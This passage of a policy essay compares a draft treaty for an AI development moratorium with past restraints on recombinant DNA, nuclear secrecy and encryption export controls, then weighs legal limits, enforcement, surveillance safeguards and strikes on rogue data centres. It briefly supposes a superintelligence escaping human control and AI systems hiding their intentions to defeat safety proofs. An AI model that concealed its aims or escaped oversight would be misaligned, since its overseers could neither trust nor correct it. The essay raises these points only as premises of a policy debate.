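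| Cloned or edited children | Low then; start-ups have since shown interest in editing | Many fertility clinics could learn | Hard before a birth | Good: IVF, embryo testing |
| Mirror bacteria | Almost none | A very small field | Hard, but decades away | Good: making mirror molecules chemically |
| Frontier AI | Enormous | A few companies for the largest runs; thousands of people for methods | Easy for large runs, hard for research | Partial: existing models, narrow systems |

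The participants at Asilomar noted that their technique had no practical application yet. Genentech, the first large company to use it, opened the following year. The biologists who paused therefore had careers at stake but no shareholders, whereas AI companies are being asked to pause after raising enormous sums to build exactly what campaigners want to forbid. A government can still regulate a science once it is profitable, as Cambridge's council did in 1981, but the council set conditions for the companies and did not tell them to stop.

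An AI moratorium may be easier to coordinate in one respect, because only a handful of companies can attempt the largest training runs, fewer than the laboratories that paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. But the biologists knew one another, reviewed one another's papers and depended on a few public funders, so a colleague's disapproval could hurt a career. Rival AI companies in two hostile countries have much less influence over each other. And if better methods make dangerous training cheap, the number of groups able to do it will be closer to the number of fertility clinics. In that field, one scientist, He Jiankui, was enough to bring about the birth of gene-edited babies.

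Compared with the biological bans, the main advantage of an AI moratorium is that large training runs are easier to detect. A laboratory can grow a modified virus in a small room, where satellites cannot detect it, but a training run with thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a town. A legal limit on large runs would therefore probably be easier to police than any of the biological bans, which have relied mainly on scientists' honesty, their wish to publish and their need for grants. A ban on studying better training methods would be as hard to police as the biological bans, and regulators could not use grants as leverage.

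The restraints have also been easiest to keep where people could get most of the benefit another way. A couple who can't have a cloned child can usually have a child by IVF. A drug company can make mirror proteins chemically, as WHO points out, so it doesn't need a mirror bacterium. Campaigners for an AI moratorium make a similar offer when they exempt medical systems and let people keep using existing models. Those systems would provide some of what AI developers promise, such as better diagnosis and faster drug discovery. But the developers are trying to build one system that can do nearly any mental work, which a collection of narrow systems would not give them.

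## Precedents from nuclear physics and cryptography

Restraints in biology mostly stopped experiments. In nuclear physics and cryptography, governments also tried to stop people from publishing and teaching what they knew, as Article VIII of the draft treaty would do for AI training methods. Nuclear physicists had first tried to keep their knowledge secret themselves.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

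In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each fission caused two more, the eightieth generation alone would split 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, and the whole chain would take about a millionth of a second. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought about such a reaction since 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, and feared that somebody would build a bomb with it.

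In January 1939 Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

In March the Columbia group found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to delay publication and outvoted Fermi, who then asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold its future results, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted the secret could be kept. Under the plan, scientists would still send papers to journals to prove who had discovered what first, but would share them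 only among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris. Szilard had written to him on 2 February, a letter he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, and had promised a cable if the Americans decided on secrecy. When weeks passed without one, the French assumed that he had given up, and they published their own discovery of the neutrons. When the request finally came, they had several reasons to refuse. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle. His group doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already made the same discovery,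 so the finding seemed to be public already.

On 7 April Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish. His group's next paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of 1945, also names Joliot-Curie as the physicist who refused, but he did so partly because the promised cable never came.

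Physicists commonly withheld results only after the war began. In 1940 Columbia persuaded a furious Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor could use it. German scientists got this wrong later that year and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might have changed the course of the war, though some historians believe German officials would have rejected carbon anyway because purifying it was expensive.

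The US government told the physicists they could censor themselves if they wanted to. In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission. His committee allowed harmless papers to be published and circulated the rest privately, and within weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

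Voluntary secrecy is therefore possible, but it took a world war and a common enemy to get a few noncommercial laboratories to agree to it. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, but they do so to stay ahead of one another. Szilard, by contrast, wanted rival laboratories to share their results with one another and hide them only from hostile governments.

### Information that is "born secret"

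The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave nuclear secrecy a legal basis by creating a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless officials decided that publication was safe. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret from the start until an official releases it, which is why people call it "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design has restricted data as soon as she thinks of it, even if she has never seen a government document.

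A person can lawfully come up with restricted data but may commit a crime by telling someone about it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. Someone who intended either result faced up to twenty, and a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death if the person meant to injure the United States. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let private companies build reactors, and later abolished the death penalty for this offence. The ten-year sentence remains in force, as does the born-secret rule, which treats such data as classified from the moment it is created.

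The rule ended most American nuclear cooperation with Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, and Britain went on to build its own. Some research on laser fusion power remained secret until the 1990s.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews and wanted to show that nuclear secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. Officials said much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

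The government wanted a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely grant one, but Judge Robert Warren did in March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and develop the bomb sooner.

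Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", a difference he called a "disparity of risk". He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Supporters of an AI moratorium reason in much the same way about irreversible harm. In both cases the argument is weak because it is based on how bad each of the two mistakes would be, but not on how likely each one is. Warren did have some evidence, since Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, swore that the article described the essential design of a hydrogen bomb. But experts on the magazine's side disagreed about the danger.

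The order also made the case hard to discuss. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to public libraries to research the bomb, and Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979) that he could not confirm or deny anything others published if doing so hinted at the article's contents.

In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days (*The H-Bomb Case*). No appeal court decided whether it was constitutional, or whether the government can own a secret that a private citizen works out for himself. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb.

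### Controlling uranium instead of ideas

The design for a nuclear weapon does little harm without the enriched uranium or plutonium to build it. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, spent more than four fifths of its money producing these materials and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. In the 1960s another American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen designs. Secrecy probably slowed some countries down, but the difficulty of getting uranium or plutonium seems to have done more to limit the number of nuclear states to nine.

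Scher and colleagues hope to do the same with AI chips, which are also expensive and come from few suppliers. The comparison is good for the largest training runs but gets weaker over time. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and physics sets a minimum amount for any design. If the amount needed had fallen threefold a year, as the treaty's drafters assume for training compute, it would have been about 0.8 kilograms (64/3⁴) after four years. Inspectors could hardly have guarded such small amounts, and governments would have had much more reason to control the ideas.

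### When encryption was a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments dominated the field until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public line. American law classed encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was punishable by up to ten years in prison.

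In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned an engineers' association that presenting papers on cryptography might break the law. At a conference that autumn, Hellman presented his students' work because Stanford's lawyers thought it too risky for them to speak. The following year officials imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. He could have gone to prison for two years for discussing his invention. After protests, officials lifted the order within months, and the NSA turned to asking researchers to submit their papers voluntarily, much as Breit had done.

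By the 1990s the dispute was mainly about software. Companies could usually export a product only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys, and a computer testing a million a second would need less than two weeks to try them all. In 1997 a student at Berkeley used about 250 workstations to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, and a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

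### Two rulings that code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, which filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to ridicule rules that restricted encryption but not the standard mathematical functions from which anyone could easily build it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, and at first said the same about the paper describing it. He sued in 1995.

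In May 1999 a federal appeal court in California ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication might harm national security or foreign policy. They could also delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. Fletcher concluded that this licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

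She stressed how narrow the ruling was. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and access to a court might have survived. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool, because most people want it to protect their messages and have no interest in reading it.

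In September the same court agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge. She dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. So the best-known American ruling that code is speech is not a binding precedent.

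Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code, but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. He also worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to his class (ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*). In April 2000 a different appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, wrote that national security can outweigh that protection, and that judges should consider the code's function as well as its content. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The court left the trial judge to apply this test to the new rules, so it never decided whether the controls were lawful. In a third case, Philip Karn could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing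 the code printed in it. The Belfer Center described the courts as split.

### What the encryption controls cost

The lawsuits were only one reason the US government loosened its export controls. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, American companies complained of lost sales, and shops and banks needed encryption to do business online. In January 2000 the government let people publish source code online without a licence if they notified officials, and let companies export most consumer products after a single review.

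Until then, American companies often sold products with weak encryption abroad, and researchers censored themselves for fear of offending the officials who issued licences. The rules did damage even after they ended, because many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys. Researchers found in 2015 that attackers could make them use one.

Some of the harm that officials feared did happen. They had warned that terrorists and drug smugglers would hide their messages, and police now often complain that they cannot read suspects' phones. The controls probably delayed this by several years. But strong encryption also protects everybody's bank accounts and medical records, and few people would now give up that protection to make spying easier.

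AI resembles each of these fields in some ways:

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | AI training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the state control a scarce material instead? | Yes, uranium and plutonium | No, any computer will do | Yes for large runs, less each year |
| Did the knowledge have mass civilian use? | Little for weapon designs, more for reactors | Yes, nearly everyone online | Yes, including medicine and programming |
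| Did controls outlast their reason? | Partly, as with laser fusion | Yes, for years | No general controls yet |

Controls are harder to keep when a technology has civilian uses, because each year more people lose something by obeying them. The controls also mostly burden people who pose no danger. Most people who want a better AI training method want it to improve a product, whereas thermonuclear weapons were sought almost entirely by governments.

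The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 ran into similar trouble. A letter from the Commerce Department barred only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but the company could not check every user's nationality. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable models elsewhere. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein, sees the controls as a repeat of the fight over encryption. However, the letter restricted finished models, and a rule against discussing how to train them would be more like the encryption controls.

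### How a court might treat a ban on training methods

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered what would happen if Congress classified AI research as it does nuclear research. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and teach them, but not a model's parameters, which don't communicate ideas between people. They therefore expect courts to treat classification as a prior restraint, so the government would have to prove that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They think a requirement to get approval before releasing a model would be much more likely to be upheld.

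Scher also helped to draft the treaty, so the paper's doubts about research classification don't come from an opponent of research controls. But his institute's page on the work, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls it a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise. The paper also wrongly reports that the Bernstein court denied protection to object code, when Fletcher left that question open. This error weakens its argument about parameters, which relies on their resemblance to object code. Other lawyers disagree about parameters too. Civil society groups warned that export controls on parameters might violate the First Amendment, and Lawfare published a response arguing against a general right to distribute them.

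Warren's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it would help the government meet the test for a prior restraint, because he counted a few years' head start for another country as irreparable harm. A paper that halved the compute needed for a dangerous model would also save about seven and a half months, on the treaty's assumptions. But Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas experts dispute whether a superintelligence would be dangerous at all. He could also say that the public didn't need the technical details, while AI researchers may need them to check whether the danger is real.

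A judge would probably refuse to suppress an ordinary paper on training methods. The government would have a better chance if the paper gave precise instructions for something most experts agreed was catastrophic and nobody had published them elsewhere.

Congress might try to avoid the rule against prior restraints by punishing researchers after they publish. Courts are also suspicious of laws that single out speech by its subject, but they sometimes defer to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to foreign groups the government had listed as terrorist. Congress could cite this case to defend a ban on training an enemy's AI engineers. It offers much less support for a ban on teaching American students or publishing to the world, because the Court stressed that people remained free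 to speak independently of the listed groups.

The treaty would let an official add new methods to the restricted list immediately. If an American law copied that power without clear criteria and quick access to a court, it would have much the same procedural defects that Fletcher found in the encryption rules.

A ceiling on training compute would be easier to defend, since it regulates what people do with machines. A company barred from running 10,000 chips for a week could still publish everything it knows about training. Fletcher contrasted the encryption rules with building permits. A newspaper needs a permit to build a printing plant, but courts don't normally treat that requirement as censorship.

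## How far enforcement would have to reach, at home and abroad

A ceiling on training compute might not hold back AI for long, even if courts upheld it. How much force a moratorium needs depends mainly on how long it must last and how many countries must obey it. A two-year limit on the largest training runs in one country might need only a few inspectors. A worldwide halt of several decades would need far more enforcement, and some critics doubt that a free society could sustain one.

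### A pause that nobody ends

Matthew Barnett, who now argues for faster AI development, warned in 2023 that a pause could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end.

Barnett saw three ways this could happen. Governments might openly pass an indefinite ban. They might extend a temporary one, as Germany did with nuclear power. Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but none of them restarted, and the last German reactor closed in 2023. Or governments might regulate so strictly that hardly anyone could comply. Barnett thought something like this had happened to nuclear power in the United States, where building a plant is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

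A moratorium on AI may be especially hard to end. Nobody can strictly prove that a system is safe if it might be hiding its intentions, so a rule that demands proof could last for decades. The hardware overhang also grows during a pause, so officials who were nervous about ending the pause after two years would have more reason to be nervous after ten. And people who want to protect jobs, or who dislike AI, might fight to keep the moratorium after the original danger had passed.

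Biologists lifted their pause on recombinant DNA after seven months, so a moratorium won't inevitably be extended. But they had a safe way to test the danger.

Barnett worried mainly about what it would take to enforce a long halt. Based on estimates of how much computing the human brain does, he thought people might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years, would cancel the increase. Better training methods would lower the cost even faster.

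Every country would also have a strong reason to break a moratorium. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and Barnett expected advanced AI to enrich a country far more than banking secrecy does. He concluded, with some hesitation, that a halt of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He thought even that would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe, but he found the evidence available in 2023 much too weak.

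Critics replied that people would abandon the pause before they accepted such a state. That is plausible in a democracy, where a long halt would then collapse rather than turn into tyranny. But governments usually expand surveillance gradually, asking for a little more after each evasion, and each request can look reasonable. About a quarter of the world's people also live under closed autocracies, which would not ask for their consent.

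### Watching researchers instead of home computers

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, would restrict research so that training never becomes cheap enough to do on a home computer.

Suppose that training a dangerous model costs $1 million today, and that inspectors lose control once it costs $1,000, about the price of a home computer. Suppose also that the price of compute halves every two and a half years, and that better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. The table shows how long inspectors would keep control.

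| Effect of the research restrictions | Fall in cost each year | Years until $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 5 |
| New methods arrive at half the usual pace | 2.3-fold | 8 |
| No new methods, but chips keep improving | 1.3-fold | 25 |
| No new methods and no better chips | None | Never |

The drafters' reply is therefore correct if the restrictions work almost perfectly. Article VIII would cover the design of more efficient chips as well as training methods, so it is aimed at the bottom row. But a ban that only halved the pace of new methods would gain about three years. In that case, people would lose much of their freedom to do research, and their computers would still not stay private for long.

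Enforcing the ban would require watching people, because anyone with even basic technical knowledge might find a better method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and a state could keep track of that many. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

AI agents might also find better methods. Monitoring what people ask models to do would intrude on ordinary users, and the drafters hoped to avoid much the same kind of intrusion by restricting research.

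### Whether a race concentrates power more

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that monitors chips and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They say a halt would give everyone else time to decide who should have such power.

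This argument assumes that superintelligence is possible and that somebody could control it. If nobody can build one, no company will use it to rule the world, but the inspectors would still have their powers from the first day. If a superintelligence escaped all human control, which is the drafters' main fear, its owners wouldn't rule anyone. So the argument should appeal most to people who expect researchers to solve the control problem soon, and those people have less reason to want a halt.

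The drafters also compare their treaty with only one alternative, an AI race. Governments could limit the companies' power in other ways, such as placing public inspectors inside them or breaking up the largest. A halt would also leave today's models in use. A secret police force could already use them to read millions of private messages, and government supervision of every large computing cluster might make this easier.

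Still, a person who fears concentrated power has reason to worry even if the government stays out of AI. The drafters' reply is a good answer to someone who thinks only governments threaten liberty, but it doesn't justify accepting any particular power in the treaty without safeguards.

### Safeguards at home

Scher and colleagues point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. One of its programmes shows how safeguards can fail. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let officials obtain business records relevant to terrorism investigations. This power was set to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020. The National Security Agency used the power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, with the approval of a secret court that heard only the government's side. The public learned the details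 in 2013 because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked them. Two years later, a federal appeal court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

The power had an expiry date, a definition limiting its scope and a supervising court, but for years none of these safeguards stopped the programme. A law enforcing an AI moratorium could include the same safeguards and several others.

| Safeguard | What it would help prevent | How it might fail |
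|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency | Legislators renew them out of habit |
| Conditions for lifting the halt | A halt that continues after the danger has passed | Nobody can meet the conditions, or enforcers judge them |
| Open courts | Punishment of people who did nothing unlawful | Judges defer to secret evidence |
| Narrow definitions | Spread of the law to ordinary research | People exploit gaps, so officials widen the definitions |
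| Compensation | A few people bearing the whole cost; specialists selling their skills elsewhere | A rival government pays more |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret training runs and secret abuse by inspectors | The law protects people who report only one of these |

An expiry date conflicts with any halt that must last until someone has shown that superintelligence is safe. If the date arrives first, the halt ends while the danger remains, and developers who have been saving chips can resume immediately. The draft treaty therefore has no expiry date, only a review conference every three years. But amending it requires consensus on its Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either country could block a proposal to relax the limits, and the other could then escape them only by leaving the treaty.

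Legislators could reduce this conflict by separating the halt from the powers that enforce it. A limit on training compute could stay in place until certain conditions were met, while the powers to track and imprison researchers lapsed every two years unless the legislature renewed them. If those powers lapsed, large training runs would still be illegal, and officials could still close a data centre that hosted one.

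Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the halt until there is a field of safety research with a long record of success, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might also want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power first. These are real problems, but unemployment would not justify imprisoning researchers, so it should not be a reason to keep the prison terms in force. A body independent of the enforcement agency should judge whether the conditions hold, because the agency's staff would lose their jobs if the halt ended.

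A judge can protect a researcher from an overreaching official only if the law defines clearly and narrowly what it forbids. In a footnote, the drafters suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the researcher intended to build it, unless the country had also adopted the treaty's presumption about intent.

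Compensation is the least coercive safeguard. In 1994 the United States and other governments opened a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly to keep them from selling their skills to other countries. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, which is small compared with what companies spend on data centres. Paying them would also be fairer, because they would be giving up their careers for everyone's safety.

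Article X of the draft treaty would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum. But it covers only people who report breaches of the treaty or activities that could cause extinction. An inspector who reported colleagues for using chip records to spy on journalists might not qualify. A national law should protect that inspector too, because otherwise the public may never learn that the enforcers are breaking the rules.

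### The rogue data centre

Domestic enforcement would not stop a foreign government that refused to join a moratorium. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

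A writer for Vice complained in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his plan might cause. Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant using conventional weapons to destroy a data centre that might otherwise kill everyone on Earth, even if its owner had nuclear weapons.

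LessWrong readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed about whether it called for violence. One thought it described ordinary treaty enforcement, which tends to prevent wars because everyone knows the rules. Another answered that a country outside the treaty has broken no agreement, so bombing it just imposes other countries' will. The second argument is better. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky defends lawful force as predictable and avoidable, and a government could avoid being bombed by shutting down its cluster, but it would then be obeying rules that its rivals wrote and it never accepted.

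Article XII of the draft treaty sets out a milder sequence, in which members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, a member could sabotage the project with computer attacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. The member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change the target country's government.

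However, any member with "credible evidence" could decide on its own to attack, and in an emergency it could skip the earlier steps. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Because of the presumption about intent, an unauthorised run slightly above 10²⁴ operations would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though developers have already published models trained with more computation. The treaty requires attacks to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing in such a case, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether its attack met that requirement.

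Members may be able to enforce a moratorium on each other without bombing. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside data centres that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Such a switch kills nobody, but either country could use it in an unrelated quarrel, and a hacker might find a way to use it too.

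### What the UN Charter allows

Under the UN Charter of 1945, states may not use or threaten force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Authorisation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could therefore authorise a strike on a data centre in a small country without powerful allies, but not one in the United States or China, where companies build the most capable AI, because either country could veto it.

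The second exception is self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also act just before an attack. They often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

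Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 too. They argue that a superintelligence could threaten every country so quickly that countries may have to act first to defend themselves. But a training run is not an armed attack, and the government behind it probably doesn't want to hurt anyone. If fear of an accident were enough to justify self-defence, a country could lawfully bomb a neighbour's badly run nuclear power station.

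States have occasionally accepted the bombing of a hazard that no enemy had caused. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall and began leaking oil. British jets bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no government protested. But unlike a working data centre in another country, the ship had been abandoned by its salvage crew, had nobody aboard, and was not on foreign territory.

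Article XII might make such attacks lawful against governments that had signed the treaty, since countries can agree to some intervention in advance, as African Union members have for cases of genocide and other grave crimes. But lawyers dispute whether old consent is still valid when the current government objects. The article cannot make attacks lawful against a country that never joined, because treaties don't bind outsiders and the Charter takes precedence over other agreements. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said on the Effective Altruism Forum that they knew of no treaty that permits force against an outsider that hasn't attacked a member first. The draft would also allow attacks on countries that had withdrawn, which raises the same legal problem.

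### The ethics of attacking early

An unlawful attack might still be morally right. Philosophers who study the ethics of war usually distinguish a pre-emptive attack, on an enemy who is about to strike, from a preventive attack, on someone who may become dangerous later. They are much more willing to permit pre-emptive attacks.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allowed a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intended to injure it and was actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, a rogue training run could meet the conditions on preparation and danger, but it would not meet the one on intent, because its developers would expect to survive and prosper.

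AI can be a risk without anyone's hostile intent, but an enemy's threats are evidence that a danger is real. Without such threats, an attacker has to rely on technical forecasts, and experts disagree about the forecasts for AI.

Governments have relied on mistaken forecasts before. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they said it had chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found any stockpiles. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with a long record of opposing war, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. He feared that nuclear war would otherwise destroy civilisation. That hasn't happened so far, which doesn't prove the danger was small, but a war in 1948 would have killed millions to prevent something that may never happen.

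The philosopher David Luban argued in *Preventive War* (2004) that a general permission to attack early would make wars far more common, since rivals always have some reason to fear each other's future strength. A rule that allowed the United States to bomb a Chinese data centre would also allow China to bomb one in Texas. Knowing this, each government might strike first for fear of the other.

The people most likely to die in the bombing of a data centre would be technicians, guards and cleaners, who have done little or nothing to lose their right not to be killed. The data centre might also store a hospital's records or process a bank's payments. The draft treaty would require attackers to limit such harm where practical, "subject to mission requirements". Cutting the electricity supply or sabotaging the cooling would usually be better than bombing.

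Even someone who counts only lives needs to know how much of the danger the attack would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rogue project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that bombing it has a 2% chance of starting a war that kills 1 billion. The expected death toll is 80 million from the project and 20 million from the war, so bombing seems justified if it removes the whole danger. But if the country soon rebuilds in secret and the attack removes only a tenth of the danger, bombing saves 8 million lives on average, while the risk of war still carries an expected toll of 20 million.

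### Bombing reactors in Iraq and enrichment plants in Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. The reactor had not started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had visited the site that January. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

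People still dispute whether the raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when an American-led coalition defeated it ten years later. Without a reactor to make plutonium, its scientists had to try enriching uranium, which was difficult and slow. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. On her account, Iraq had only drifted towards a weapons programme before the raid, and Saddam Hussein started a determined, secret one because of it. By one estimate the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000, and inspectors discovered its size only after the Gulf War.

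The raid probably closed one route to a bomb and made Iraq try harder on another. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, it might well have succeeded. But an attack doesn't always have this effect. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria does not seem to have built another.

More recent evidence comes from Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. But inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have not been able to enter the bombed sites since. In the quarter before the agency's November 2026 meeting, they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

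The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched nearly to weapons grade when the bombing began, but it cannot establish how much is left or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). About 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the full stock could supply about ten bombs.

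The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has not let anyone inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

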